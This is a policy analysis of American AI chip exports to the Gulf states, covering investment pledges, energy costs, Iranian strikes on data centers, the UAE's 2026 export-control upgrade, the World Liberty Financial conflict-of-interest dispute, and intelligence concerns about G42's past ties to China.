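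The Saudi pledge is the hardest to believe. The kingdom promised $1 trillion, more than PIF's whole portfolio of about $910 billion. *Saudi Arabia’s $1trn wealth pot suffers an identity crisis* (2026) cites calculations by Tim Callen of the Arab Gulf States Institute (AGSI) that PIF lost 2.2 percent on its investments in 2024 and twice that in 2025, while global stock markets rose by more than 40 percent over the two years. PIF reported a 2025 profit of $17 billion, more than double the year before, according to Arab News' *Public Investment Fund revenue rises 9% to $120bn* (2026), but that figure includes earnings from companies in its portfolio. AGSI's *Evaluating the PIF’s Financial Performance and New Strategic Direction* (2026) finds that the fund's new strategy puts more weight on returns and less on growth. PIF may still buy AI shares, but it is unlikely to have $1 trillion to spend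 on them.

The UAE has done better. It promised $1.4 trillion over ten years, an average of $140 billion a year, and Semafor reports that the UAE and the United States announced more than $100 billion in deals in the first year. That figure comes from the US-UAE Business Council, which exists to promote such deals, and it combines trade with investment and counts announcements rather than payments. Even so, it suggests the Emirati pledge is at least the right order of magnitude.

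### Cheap electricity and fast construction

American companies have money for more data centers than they can power. In 2024 Dominion Energy, the main utility in Northern Virginia, warned that large new sites might wait up to seven years for a grid connection. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said in October 2026 that demand still exceeded supply. The company had just spent less than analysts expected, partly because outside suppliers delivered capacity late.

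Soliman (2025), in *From Crude to Compute*, argues that the Gulf can relieve this shortage. The six states of the Gulf Cooperation Council (the three discussed here plus Kuwait, Oman and Bahrain) hold 21.4 percent of the world's natural gas reserves and are adding solar and nuclear power. He thinks they could install 5 to 10 percent of the world's new AI chips over the next decade, compared with less than 5 percent for the European Union. The Middle East Institute in Washington published the study before the war. The General Catalyst Institute, whose parent is a venture capital firm that invests in Anthropic, helped fund it.

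Low electricity prices are the weaker half of this case. Saudi industry pays about 5 US cents per kilowatt-hour, while American industry paid an average of a little over 8 cents in 2024. A one-gigawatt data center running all year uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours, so paying 3 cents less for each saves about $263 million. But Stargate UAE, the one-gigawatt first phase of the Abu Dhabi campus, costs $30 billion to build, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by The Straits Times. Spread over five years, that is $6 billion a year, so cheaper power lowers the total annual cost by only about 4 percent.

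Opening early is worth much more than cheaper electricity. One gigawatt can run about 714,000 H100s at 1.4 kilowatts each. If each chip rents for $2 an hour, a year of operation brings in $12.5 billion before costs, nearly 50 times the annual saving on electricity. A Gulf site that opened just six months before an American one would be attractive even at American power prices.

The Gulf's record on speed is middling so far. Trump and the Emirati president announced the Abu Dhabi campus in May 2025. The first Nvidia chips arrived a year later, Hancock reports, and the first 200 megawatts are due by the end of 2026, about 19 months after the announcement. In 2024, xAI got 100,000 Nvidia chips running in Memphis, Tennessee, in 122 days, using mobile gas turbines while it waited for more power from the grid. xAI started with an empty factory, whereas G42 started with desert and had to wait for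 American export licenses. But xAI showed that an American company willing to burn gas on site does not have to wait seven years. Turbine makers have since accumulated long order backlogs, which slow projects in both the Gulf and the United States.

Soliman also argues that Gulf sovereign funds have an advantage because they can commit capital without "complex parliamentary budget processes". He is probably right that this saves time, but the Gulf monarchies can offer that speed to a coalition of democracies because they are not democracies themselves.

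The plans are large compared with the region's power systems. At full load, the five-gigawatt campus would use about 44 terawatt-hours a year, or 6 percent of what all six Gulf states generated in 2023. The four reactors at Barakah, the UAE's only nuclear plant, produce roughly the same amount, which is about a quarter of the country's electricity. Humain has signed deals for almost three gigawatts more in Saudi Arabia, according to ECFR's *Trump’s AI thaw*.

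Summer heat reduces the Gulf's energy advantage. Air conditioning pushes Gulf electricity demand to its peak in July and August, when data centers also need the most cooling. The UAE has idle power stations in winter, but a data center needs power all year, so the country has to build new capacity for it.

Cooling a large data center can take a lot of water, but supplying that water in the Gulf would require relatively little electricity. A data center that cools by evaporation uses around 1.8 liters per kilowatt-hour, or about 16 million cubic meters a year for one gigawatt. Much of that would have to come from desalinated seawater. Modern desalination plants need about 4 kilowatt-hours per cubic meter, so producing the water would take less than 1 percent of the electricity the data center uses. However, the plants are vulnerable to attack because they sit on the coast, within easy range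 of Iran.

Gas may be the tightest limit on powering data centers, because large reserves help only if the gas can reach the power station. The UAE still buys part of its supply from Qatar by pipeline, and Kuwait, despite its oil, has had power cuts in recent summers. According to Goldman Sachs research from March, quoted in The National (2026), the war had caused "sharp declines in oil and gas production".

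### Serving Asia and Africa from the Gulf

Undersea cables between Europe, Asia and Africa already pass through the region. Soliman proposes that American companies use Gulf data centers to sell computing power to countries in the Middle East, Africa and South Asia that cannot build enough of their own. These markets have more than 1.5 billion people. Customers there would come to depend on Nvidia chips and American cloud software before Chinese companies had much to sell them. ECFR notes that Humain's deal with the American firms AMD and Cisco is explicitly meant for global markets.

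The Gulf's closeness to users in India is a limited advantage. A signal takes about 20 milliseconds to get from Mumbai to Abu Dhabi and back, compared with at least 130 to Virginia and back. The difference matters for live voice or for controlling machines, but someone who waits several seconds for a chatbot's answer will not notice an extra tenth of a second. Models can be trained far from their users. India, the biggest market near the Gulf, is also building its own large data centers, so it may not need to rent from the Gulf.

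Soliman wants the six states to join their sites into one regional network. That would require Saudi Arabia and the UAE to cooperate, but Axios' *The year that shook the Gulf* (2026) called their relationship a "messy divorce".

### Would China fill the gap?

Supporters of chip sales often argue that if Washington refuses the Gulf states, they will buy from China. Something like this has already happened. According to ECFR, the Biden administration effectively barred shipments of Nvidia's best chips to Saudi Arabia and the UAE in late 2023 because it worried about their ties to Chinese firms. Chinese companies then entered the market with AI platforms that had few or no restrictions on use. Huawei had opened a cloud data center in Riyadh that September.

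But these companies were offering software and cloud services, and the Gulf's gigawatt plans need more chips than Huawei had. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips that year, and that most or all would go to customers in China. Kessler had reason to give a low number, since it made American export controls look effective, and some outside estimates were several times higher. Even so, around the same time Huawei was reportedly offering Gulf buyers only a few thousand chips of an older model.

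Huawei reportedly planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026, equivalent to about 480,000 H100s because each is roughly 80 percent as fast. RUSI's *Silicon Sandstorms* puts the UAE's 2025 deal with Washington at up to 500,000 H100s a year. Even Huawei's entire planned output of the 910C would therefore have fallen slightly short of the most Washington had offered the UAE, and Beijing needed those chips at home to replace the Nvidia chips it was keeping out. The shortfall would be much larger if the Emirati chips are the newer Blackwells, as ECFR says.

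Soliman agrees that China cannot yet supply data centers on this scale abroad, and thinks the United States has a limited time to lock the Gulf into its technology. He cites Malaysia as the first foreign country to deploy Huawei's AI servers nationally. That example is weaker than it sounds, because a Malaysian deputy minister announced the 3,000-chip project in May 2025 and her office withdrew the remarks the next day.

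Huawei's shortage of chips gives Washington a reason to make a deal quickly, because the American advantage may not last. But it also leaves the Gulf states with no other supplier for now, so Washington has less need to hurry and can ask for more. The Gulf states can more credibly threaten to turn to China for models, because anyone can download China's open-weight models and run them on whatever chips they have. RUSI expects Beijing to promote these models and Huawei's cloud services harder in response to the Gulf deals.

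The Gulf states have not given up China in return for American chips. Reuters reported that the UAE agreed to cut AI ties with China, but ECFR found in November 2025 that the Gulf governments did not intend to make such a break permanent. Saudi Arabia had signed preliminary agreements with several Chinese technology firms that September, and Alibaba had opened its second data center in Dubai in October. *Where will Gulf sovereign wealth funds focus their security investments?* (Belbagi, 2026) reports that nearly half of the $53.9 billion that Gulf funds invested in the first half of 2026 went to the United States, with China the second-largest destination. The Gulf governments seem to lean strongly toward Washington but want to keep both relationships.

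### Data centers as targets

The war began on February 28, 2026, with American and Israeli air strikes on Iran. Iran answered with missiles and drones against Gulf neighbors that host American forces. In March its attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. According to CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026), the Revolutionary Guards published a list of 29 technology sites in the region they intended to hit, including some owned by Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. On July 21 Iran struck the Amazon site in Bahrain again, saying that Amazon provides cloud services for US military intelligence. By August, CNN had counted at least five data centers that Iran or the United States had attacked. In September, Amazon was still reporting disruption to its services in the region.

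Stargate UAE is itself on the list of threatened sites. Iran's armed forces released a video in April with a map of the site, and two people confirmed to Reuters that the campus is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops. Six people told Reuters that the UAE is quietly revising the plan for the whole campus. The first gigawatt will probably go ahead with added protection, while the other four will be spread around the country. Officials are considering air defenses, underground halls and, for the most sensitive data, rooms inside mountains. G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned.

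Dispersing the campus makes sense as a defense against missiles, but developers train the largest models on chips packed close together because the chips constantly exchange data. Separate sites are fine for answering users' questions, so a dispersed Stargate would suit Soliman's plan to serve Asia and Africa better than it would suit frontier training.

The war also weakened the economic case for building in the Gulf. CNN reports that insurance costs are "ballooning" and that some insurers will not take on certain risks at all. On a $30 billion site, an expected loss of 1 percent a year comes to $300 million, more than the $263 million saved on electricity. Nobody knows the real risk, but 1 percent does not seem high for a building on Iran's published target list.

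Opinions differ on how far companies will pull back. Joe Dominguez, chief executive of Constellation, told Axios that no one was rushing to build $20 billion data centers in Saudi Arabia or the UAE after Iran's strikes. Constellation sells nuclear power to data centers in the United States, so it gains if they stay there. *UAE plans for AI unaffected by Iranian threat to region* (Combs, 2026), a report in an Abu Dhabi newspaper, quotes a prediction by speakers at a forum that major companies "aren't going to walk away". The revised plans for the campus suggest that companies will stay but their projects will become slower and more expensive.

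Investment by Gulf funds has held up better than Gulf real estate. The five biggest spenders among the funds invested almost $26 billion from March to May, according to Hancock (2026), and Belbagi calls the total for the first half of the year a record. But DW reported worries that the war would cut the region's investment abroad, and in May Axios described the 2025 pledges as "in limbo". Lower oil and gas income may still reduce the funds' investment later, since deals that close in wartime often began before the war.

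The war also gave the UAE a chance to show the value of its alignment with the United States. It hosted American forces at Al Dhafra while Iran attacked the base, and its ambassador in Washington reaffirmed the $1.4 trillion investment plan that spring. Few of the democracies on Washington's favored lists have come under missile fire because of their ties to the United States. For anyone who judges members by conduct, hosting American forces under attack is a better argument for including the UAE than any investment pledge.

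It may also make the Gulf governments more cautious. CSIS reports that they are asking whether alignment with Washington caused the threat instead of protecting them from it. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026), from a think tank that favors military restraint, blames the United States for treating investment in data centers as a loyalty test and then using the centers for military purposes. Iran has its own reasons for attacking its neighbors and might have hit the data centers anyway. Either way, a coalition that puts its computing power in the Gulf would have to help defend it, with interceptors that Taiwan and Poland also want.

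### Building the same capacity elsewhere

Critics of the Gulf deals argue that the United States and its democratic allies could build this capacity themselves. They could certainly pay for it. At $30 billion per gigawatt, the full five-gigawatt campus would cost $150 billion, or about two and a half months of the big four's capital spending. The chips would also be safer from Iran than in the Gulf, and a democratic government would have legal power over the site.

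Power and permits are harder to find. Baker Institute (2026) describes Europe as far behind on data center construction because of planning and energy constraints. Canada and Norway have plenty of hydroelectric power, but OpenAI's Norwegian site, announced in July 2025, is planned to start at 230 megawatts, less than a twentieth of the five gigawatts planned for Abu Dhabi. As long as Microsoft and its rivals cannot get capacity fast enough at home, an extra gigawatt in the Gulf adds to total capacity, even if Virginia would be a better location. The argument for the Gulf will weaken if American utilities clear their backlogs, and the bloc's lead does not depend on Abu Dhabi's five gigawatts.

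The bloc could also take Gulf money without putting its chips in the Gulf. MGX and its partners have bought Aligned Data Centers, a large American operator, and committed another $5 billion to expand it. In France, MGX plans to develop up to three gigawatts of data center capacity with the state investment bank Bpifrance and the AI company Mistral. This is the most attractive form of partnership for a coalition of democracies because the chips stay under democratic law. But the Gulf governments want more than financial returns. The UAE agreed to invest in American data centers in return for advanced chips at home, and it would have less reason to keep investing if Washington withheld them.

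## On what terms have the Gulf states received American chips?

The Gulf states have received American AI chips mainly through individual licenses, and in much smaller numbers than the announcements of May 2025 suggested. In July 2026, BIS stopped requiring licenses for the UAE's government and a short list of companies. Buyers in Saudi Arabia and Qatar still need approval for every shipment of advanced chips.

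### Licenses from 2023

Until 2023, a company in Riyadh or Abu Dhabi could order Nvidia's best chips about as easily as one in Paris. That October, BIS extended the chip controls it had written a year earlier mainly against China (*Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). The law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2023) listed 45 destinations covered by the wider license requirement, including all six members of the Gulf Cooperation Council.

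BIS built this list from existing Country Groups, which were not designed with AI in mind. The Gulf states were on it because they were in D:4, a group meant to slow the spread of missiles. Israel was in D:4 too, but BIS exempted countries that were also in A:5 or A:6, and Israel is in A:6.

BIS's official policy was to approve licenses for Gulf buyers by default, as long as they had no parent company in China or another arms-embargoed country. But large orders stalled because of the buyers' ties to Chinese firms, especially G42's. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42.

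### G42 changes partners

G42 had worked with Huawei and held shares in Chinese technology companies. In December 2023 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, said the company would phase out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. Within a few months its investment arm had sold its stake in ByteDance. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined the board. The two companies also gave security assurances to the American and Emirati governments.

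CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions* describes the investment as part of Microsoft's strategy to lead in AI cloud infrastructure worldwide, and reports that Emirati officials claimed to be "decoupling" from China in AI while trying to keep broader economic ties with both powers. G42 separated from China more fully than its owner did. According to Bloomberg, Lunate, another Abu Dhabi investment firm that Tahnoon oversees, took over G42's China-focused fund.

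G42 had therefore given up its Chinese suppliers before Washington guaranteed it any American chips, and at first the licenses went to its American partner, Microsoft. In November 2025 Microsoft disclosed that it had built up the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s in the UAE under licenses from the Biden administration, or about 6,800 of the newer H100s by BIS's performance measure. In September 2025 the Trump administration licensed Microsoft to ship in the equivalent of 60,400 more A100s, or about 19,000 H100s.

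### The agreements of May 2025

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) described the five-gigawatt Abu Dhabi campus as the largest of its kind outside the United States. G42 was to lead a consortium with American partners and start with a one-gigawatt data center. The project came under a new agreement between the two governments, the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership.

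The best-known figure, 500,000 chips a year, came from Reuters, whose sources described a preliminary agreement lasting until at least 2027. A fifth of the chips would go to the Emirati company G42, and the rest would go to American companies for their data centers in the UAE.

In return, the White House said, the UAE would invest in, build or finance American data centers at least as large and powerful as its own. Matching the whole campus would cost about $150 billion at Stargate UAE's cost per gigawatt. But the wording is loose, and the UAE could meet the commitment for far less if a minority stake in somebody else's data center counts toward the match. The Straits Times reported that the UAE also agreed to cut its AI ties with China.

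Saudi Arabia's chip deal was more commercial. Nvidia agreed to supply Humain with several hundred thousand chips over five years, starting with 18,000 GB300s. The American and Saudi governments did not sign their own AI partnership until November. Qatar's agreements from the same tour mostly concerned aircraft and defense.

None of these agreements was an export license. BIS had announced the end of the Diffusion Rule that same week, but the 2023 license requirement still covered all three countries.

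### 35,000 chips each

The first licenses that followed went to American companies operating in the UAE. In October, Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025) reported that G42, which had reportedly been left out, insisted it could safely own the most advanced chips as well as house them. Ownership mattered to G42 because it would let the company decide who could use the chips, rather than just collect rent for housing them.

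Washington partly relented a month later. On November 19, 2025, hours after President Trump hosted the Saudi crown prince at an investment forum in Washington, the Commerce Department authorized up to 35,000 GB300s each for G42 and Humain, according to Hancock (2026) in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk*. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) adds that Commerce reportedly agreed only after pressing the UAE to fulfill its investment pledges. Commerce also attached security and reporting requirements. G42 said it would run the chips under its Regulated Technology Environment, a compliance system it had built to BIS guidelines, according to Inc. Arabia.

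In October 2026, Humain announced plans for about 27,000 Nvidia processors using up to 84 megawatts, or 3.1 kilowatts per processor. At that rate, 35,000 chips would need about 109 megawatts, which is close to Just Security's estimate of 100 megawatts and equals about 2 percent of the five-gigawatt campus's capacity. Filling the campus would take about 1.6 million chips, or 46 approvals of 35,000 chips each. If the UAE actually received 500,000 GB300s a year, it would have enough in a little over three years.

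The Trump administration approved about a third more computing power for G42 than the Biden administration's Diffusion Rule would have let any Emirati company import by the end of 2025. The 35,000 GB300s equal about 134,000 H100s in rated performance, while the rule's limit for a single company with national validated status was about 100,000. The approval was still smaller than G42's request for 100,000 chips a year.

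### Promised, licensed and installed

The table separates announcements from permissions and permissions from working machines.

| Recipient | Promised or planned | Licensed | Known to be installed by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G42 (UAE) | 100,000 chips a year, reportedly | Up to 35,000 GB300s; no license needed since July 2026 | A "first batch" had arrived by July; number not public |
| American companies in the UAE | 400,000 chips a year, reportedly | Microsoft: equivalent of about 26,000 H100s by September 2025; eight companies need no license since July 2026 | Microsoft: equivalent of about 6,800 H100s by November 2025 |
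| Humain (Saudi Arabia) | 600,000 Nvidia chips over three years | Up to 35,000 GB300s | Some Nvidia Blackwells since December 2025 and AMD systems since August 2026; numbers not public |
| Qatar | No comparable chip agreement | No publicly announced approval on this scale | Not public |

The right-hand column is the least certain, because neither government publishes a count. The first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE are due to open by the end of 2026 and would have room for about 64,000 GB300s, nearly twice what Commerce approved for G42 in 2025. The site could open before all its chips arrive, however.

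Humain has several projects under way but few public results so far. TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that systems using AMD's MI355X chips went live in the kingdom and are serving customers there and abroad. Humain also plans 84 megawatts with Nvidia, 50 of them for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). That project's large-scale deployments do not begin until mid-2027.

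Humain's borrowing suggests the same pace. Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) describes two loans that Humain signed with a Saudi state fund on November 8. One, for up to $293 million, pays for processors that would draw about 25 megawatts. That is roughly 8,000 chips, a little over 1 percent of the 600,000 Humain said it would buy. The other pays for grid connections sized for a gigawatt. Humain appears to be securing electricity first and leaving most of the chips for later, which is sensible because it still needs a license for each order.

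### The UAE rule of July 2026

On July 10, 2026, BIS changed the UAE's standing with a final rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, which took effect immediately, without a public comment period. BIS published the rule in the Federal Register four days later.

BIS removed the UAE from Country Groups D:3 and D:4, which cover chemical and biological weapons and missile technology. Membership had limited which license exceptions exporters could use. For example, an American company could not temporarily send a drone controlled as missile technology to a defense trade show in the UAE without a license. BIS then added the UAE to A:5, the group that includes most of America's closest allies.

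For most A:5 countries, membership lets exporters use a broad license exception called Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), which covers some military items, satellites and sensitive industrial goods. For shipments to the UAE, exporters can use it only if the final recipient and every end user are on a new list of approved entities.

By May 2026 BIS was enforcing the chip license requirement only in the D country groups and for companies whose parents are in China or another arms-embargoed country. Leaving D:4 would therefore have freed every ordinary Emirati buyer from the requirement, so BIS kept it for the UAE and exempted only approved entities. Covington, another law firm, points out that for the most powerful chips BIS relied on the Diffusion Rule's worldwide license requirement, which it had told its officials not to enforce. Morrison Foerster reports that BIS formally repealed most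 of the Diffusion Rule in November. BIS presented its new country restrictions as additions to the existing ones, so the UAE's special arrangement presumably survives.

The approved recipients of chips fall into three groups:

- UAE government agencies, including the defense ministry and armed forces, but not state-owned corporations, contractors or grantees.
- G42 and its subsidiary Core42, which may receive chips but may not use STA.
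- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries, which may do both.

Approved entities can import any number of chips. Other companies can ask to join the list. The commerce secretary must consult the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser and decide within 30 days. BIS does not mention the Defense and Energy Departments, which normally help review export license applications. Anthropic is not among the eight American companies, although MGX owns part of it.

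Commentators disagree about how much the rule eases access to chips. Just Security describes "near-unfettered access" for the government and G42, while Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) stresses that the rule does not generally ease chip exports to the UAE. Both descriptions are fair. A hospital in Dubai still needs a license to buy one advanced server, but the approved list includes nearly everyone likely to want 100,000 chips. Just Security goes too far, though, in suggesting that G42 can now build some of the world's biggest data centers "at home and abroad". The exemption covers shipments to the UAE and transfers inside it, so G42's sites elsewhere remain subject to the rules that apply there.

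BIS estimated that the rule would reduce license applications by about 50 a year, saving $950 in processing costs. But one application can cover thousands of chips, so the estimate is a poor guide to what the rule allows.

Some of the old limits had existed only as license conditions. Just Security warned that the rule therefore removed limits on Chinese companies' remote use of Emirati data centers. BIS partly restored these limits with its November rule on remote access, which applies to data centers that rent more than 12 million TPP, roughly 200 GB300s, to companies from China or another arms-embargoed country.

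### Two Emirati companies that must become American

The approval for G42 and Core42 expires on April 6, 2027, 270 days after the rule took effect. BIS says in the preamble that if the two companies "fail to become U.S. companies" by then, they will have to apply to keep their status. The regulation itself contains only the expiry date, which applies unless BIS issues a further notice.

Morgan Lewis says that BIS never defines what it means to become a US company. G42 could register in Delaware in a few days without changing who runs it. Moving its headquarters would matter more, because export rules often depend on where a company or its ultimate parent is based. A sale would be the most demanding version. Just Security says Emirati officials have reportedly promised that G42 will be "mostly owned by U.S. investors", and it thinks this would give the US government more oversight of the company.

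If the two companies become American in a meaningful sense, the only Emirati buyers with license-free access will be government agencies, unless BIS approves others. The rule would then look more like absorbing a foreign partner's AI industry than admitting it. If the companies only change their registration, Tahnoon could keep control of a company with American status.

That status might also help G42 outside the Gulf. With an American headquarters, it could perhaps use the exemption for US companies in the five countries that BIS added to its license requirement in November.

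The deadline restores some of the leverage Washington gave up by waiving licenses, since BIS can let the approval lapse if G42 breaks its promises. But G42 can import as many chips as it can pay for and install before April, and Washington would struggle to recover them.

### The reasons BIS gave

BIS first cites military ties, namely decades of cooperation against Iran and its allies and the UAE's designation as a Major Defense Partner in September 2024. It also says the UAE "played a key role" in Operation Epic Fury, the American name for the 2026 war on Iran. Its economic reasons are that the UAE is America's largest trading partner in the Middle East, a hub for shipping and business, and a major investor in the United States. BIS also praises the UAE's own export controls and notes that BIS has an export control officer stationed there.

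BIS does not give form of government as a reason, and its explanation does not discuss democracy or human rights. The rule makes some "crime control" goods eligible for STA when government agencies are the buyers. These include certain police equipment, which BIS controls partly because governments can use it to abuse people. G42 does not have to meet the human rights condition that the Diffusion Rule set for national validated status.

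One of the economic reasons BIS gives is Emirati foreign direct investment in the United States, which it values at over $1 trillion. That figure seems closer to the $1.4 trillion the UAE has pledged over ten years than to what it has already invested. BIS also says in its press release, *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), that the UAE "reaffirmed" its commitment to matching investments in American AI infrastructure, which suggests that the UAE repeated an old promise rather than making a new one.

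The claim about export controls also deserves some skepticism. India already belonged to three of the four international export control groups when it entered A:5, whereas BIS's country table attached to the July rule marks the UAE as a member of none. The UAE may still enforce its own laws well.

Just Security finds it unclear what Washington got in return for the rule, and sees no new Emirati security commitments or visible concessions on China or Russia. This criticism is fair if the rule was meant as a trade, but BIS presents it largely as recognition of what the UAE had already done, above all during the war. *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*, from the UAE's embassy in Washington, likewise calls A:5 status formal recognition of the country as one of America's most trusted technology partners. Rewarding past conduct can make sense, but it leaves Washington with less to offer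 the next time it wants something.

### From Tier 2 to a category of its own

The UAE was an ordinary Tier 2 country in January 2025. The table compares what that status would have allowed with what BIS allows now, and with the terms for Saudi Arabia and Qatar.

| Buyer | UAE under the Diffusion Rule as written | UAE since July 2026 | Saudi Arabia and Qatar, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small local company | No license up to about 1,700 H100s a year | License for any advanced chip | License for any advanced chip |
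| Leading local AI company | Up to about 320,000 H100s in 2027, with national status | No limit for G42 and Core42, until April 6, 2027 | License for each order |
| Large American cloud company | Up to 7 percent of its chips, with universal status | No limit for the eight companies on the list | License for each order |

The largest buyers gained, but small companies lost an exemption that the Diffusion Rule would have given them. The UAE also avoided the frontier-model training limits that the Biden administration had attached to validated status, so G42 may now train a frontier model in Abu Dhabi if it has the chips and engineers.

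Saudi Arabia and Qatar remain in Country Group D:4. In November, BIS restored the formal license requirement for that group without the exemption it gave American companies in Malaysia and Brazil. Microsoft can therefore send any number of GB300s to its own data center in Abu Dhabi without a license, but it needs one to send a single GB300 to Riyadh.

Differences in government do not explain this gap. Freedom House rated all three countries Not Free in 2024, and Qatar scored higher (25 out of 100) than the UAE (18) or Saudi Arabia (8). The UAE's record as a military partner is a better explanation, but an incomplete one, because Qatar hosts the largest American air base in the Middle East and has been a Major Non-NATO Ally since 2022. Unlike Qatar, the UAE in 2026 also had a huge AI campus with American companies already committed to it, and a state AI company that had spent two years persuading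 Washington that it had left China.

Israel also has reason to complain, because it is still in A:6, a less favorable group than the one the UAE has joined. Israeli companies do not need licenses for chips, however, while most Emirati companies do. Just Security expects Israel, Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states to ask for similar treatment. If BIS agrees, Morgan Lewis expects it to use the UAE rule as a template. Access would then depend mainly on which companies BIS had listed by name rather than on a country's general status.

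The UAE's position is also easy to reverse, because BIS can amend the list by issuing another rule. In its November rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS warned that it might downgrade the export status of countries that tolerate evasion. A new administration could do so for any reason.

### The World Liberty Financial dispute

Sheikh Tahnoon, who stood to gain most from these decisions, also had financial ties to President Trump's family. The ties involve two transactions through World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company that members of the Trump family founded in 2024 with the family of Steve Witkoff, Trump's Middle East envoy.

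The first was a purchase of shares. In January 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that a company backed by Tahnoon had agreed, four days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025, to buy 49 percent of World Liberty for $500 million. Half was due up front, including $187 million for Trump family entities. The parties had not disclosed the sale.

The second involved MGX, which Tahnoon chairs. In March 2025 MGX announced that it was investing $2 billion in Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. On May 1, two weeks before Trump announced the Abu Dhabi campus, World Liberty's co-founder Zach Witkoff said MGX would pay in USD1. USD1 is World Liberty's stablecoin, a digital token designed to be worth one dollar.

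The $2 billion went to Binance, not the Trumps, but World Liberty could still profit from it. A stablecoin issuer takes in a dollar for each token, typically invests it in safe assets such as Treasury bills, and keeps the interest for as long as somebody holds the token. A report by the Democratic staff of the Senate Banking Committee cites a Bloomberg estimate that the $2 billion would earn $80 million a year at a 4 percent return, with about $30 million going to the Trump family. Binance still held more than $2 billion of USD1 in July 2025, so the interest could continue for years.

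The staff report also treats the rise in USD1's market value, from $127 million to over $2.1 billion, as enriching the two families, which overstates their gain. A stablecoin's market value is the amount in circulation, and the issuer owes holders a dollar for each token. The families profit from the interest and from any value the larger business adds to their shares.

The July rule revived the dispute because BIS singled out MGX. BIS wrote in the preamble that it "intends to favorably review" license applications involving MGX for semiconductors and servers going to the UAE. It named no other company for this treatment and gave no reason for it. Morgan Lewis points out that the statement authorizes nothing by itself, and MGX's suppliers still have to apply. CNBC's report on the rule, *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), discussed the statement alongside the Binance payment.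 Senator Elizabeth Warren condemned the decision and called for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about the rule and its security risks.

The White House has denied any conflict of interest. Trump told reporters in February 2026 that he had not known about the stake and that his sons handled the business. World Liberty said that neither Trump nor Steve Witkoff had taken part in the sale, and that the sale had nothing to do with chips. American officials have defended the policy on security grounds. In February Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state, told a House committee that G42's voluntary plan to track its chips could give American policymakers "total transparency" (Combs, 2026, *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*).

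The Emirati side has also focused on security. Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, called some of the commentary on the July rule "inaccurate" and said the UAE's new status would strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). This addresses the fear that chips will leak to China, but not why MGX chose a stablecoin issued by the president's family.

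No public evidence shows that anyone traded chips for these investments, and some facts are hard to reconcile with a simple exchange. Ten months after the reported share purchase, G42 was still waiting for its first license. When Commerce acted, it approved about a third of the chips requested for one year, and it approved the same number of chips for Humain. Humain's equal treatment is only limited evidence against an exchange, however, because the Trump Organization also has branded property projects in Saudi Arabia.

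The July rule is harder to explain without the connection. The war offers an innocent reason why only the UAE received such a rule, but not why only MGX received a promise. Even if Trump's officials acted entirely on the merits, other governments cannot verify this, and they may conclude that investing in the president's family business helps. Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, can ask Lutnick about this if he appears there on December 17.

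## Can chips and models be kept secure in the Gulf?

China could gain from American AI technology in the Gulf in three ways. Smugglers could ship the chips to China, Chinese companies could rent chips in Gulf data centers, or spies could copy the weights of a model running on them. A Gulf government could also seize a data center, or threaten to do so, to get something from Washington. Smuggling has received the most attention, but it is probably the easiest of these risks to prevent at a large site.

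Most of the public evidence concerns the UAE, which has the biggest campus and a state AI company that American intelligence agencies distrusted for years.

### What intelligence agencies reported about G42

In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that American agencies had learned in 2022 that technology had passed from G42 to Huawei and then into Chinese weapons. According to Middle East Eye's *UAE firm provided technology for China to upgrade missiles*, two of the Financial Times's sources said the technology included software for optimizing a missile's flight, which helped China upgrade its PL-15 and PL-17 air-to-air missiles. American officials believed the upgrade would give Chinese pilots more time to target American fighters in a war over Taiwan.

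The accusation is serious but unproven. The newspaper could not establish whether G42 knew about the military use, and the UAE may not have broken any law. *New Tech Transfer Between UAE and China* (2025), from FDD, a Washington think tank that takes a hard line on China, called G42's involvement unconfirmed but urged the Trump administration to consider suspending technology transfers to the UAE. Three weeks later, the Commerce Department approved G42's first chips.

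The reported transfer came before G42 broke with its Chinese partners, so the current risk depends largely on how real that break was. Fortune (2023), citing the New York Times, reported that the CIA had issued a classified report on G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao. The Jerusalem Post's *Secret CIA mission reportedly boosted US-UAE AI cooperation*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal investigation, says the agency also sent a veteran officer, Jonny Gannon, to Abu Dhabi in 2023 to judge whether G42 could be trusted. He examined its leadership, partners and security practices, and gradually became the person who told Emirati officials what changes Washington wanted. The operation reportedly eased American suspicions. That is somewhat reassuring, but the CIA was not a fully detached judge because it was also helping G42 meet American demands.

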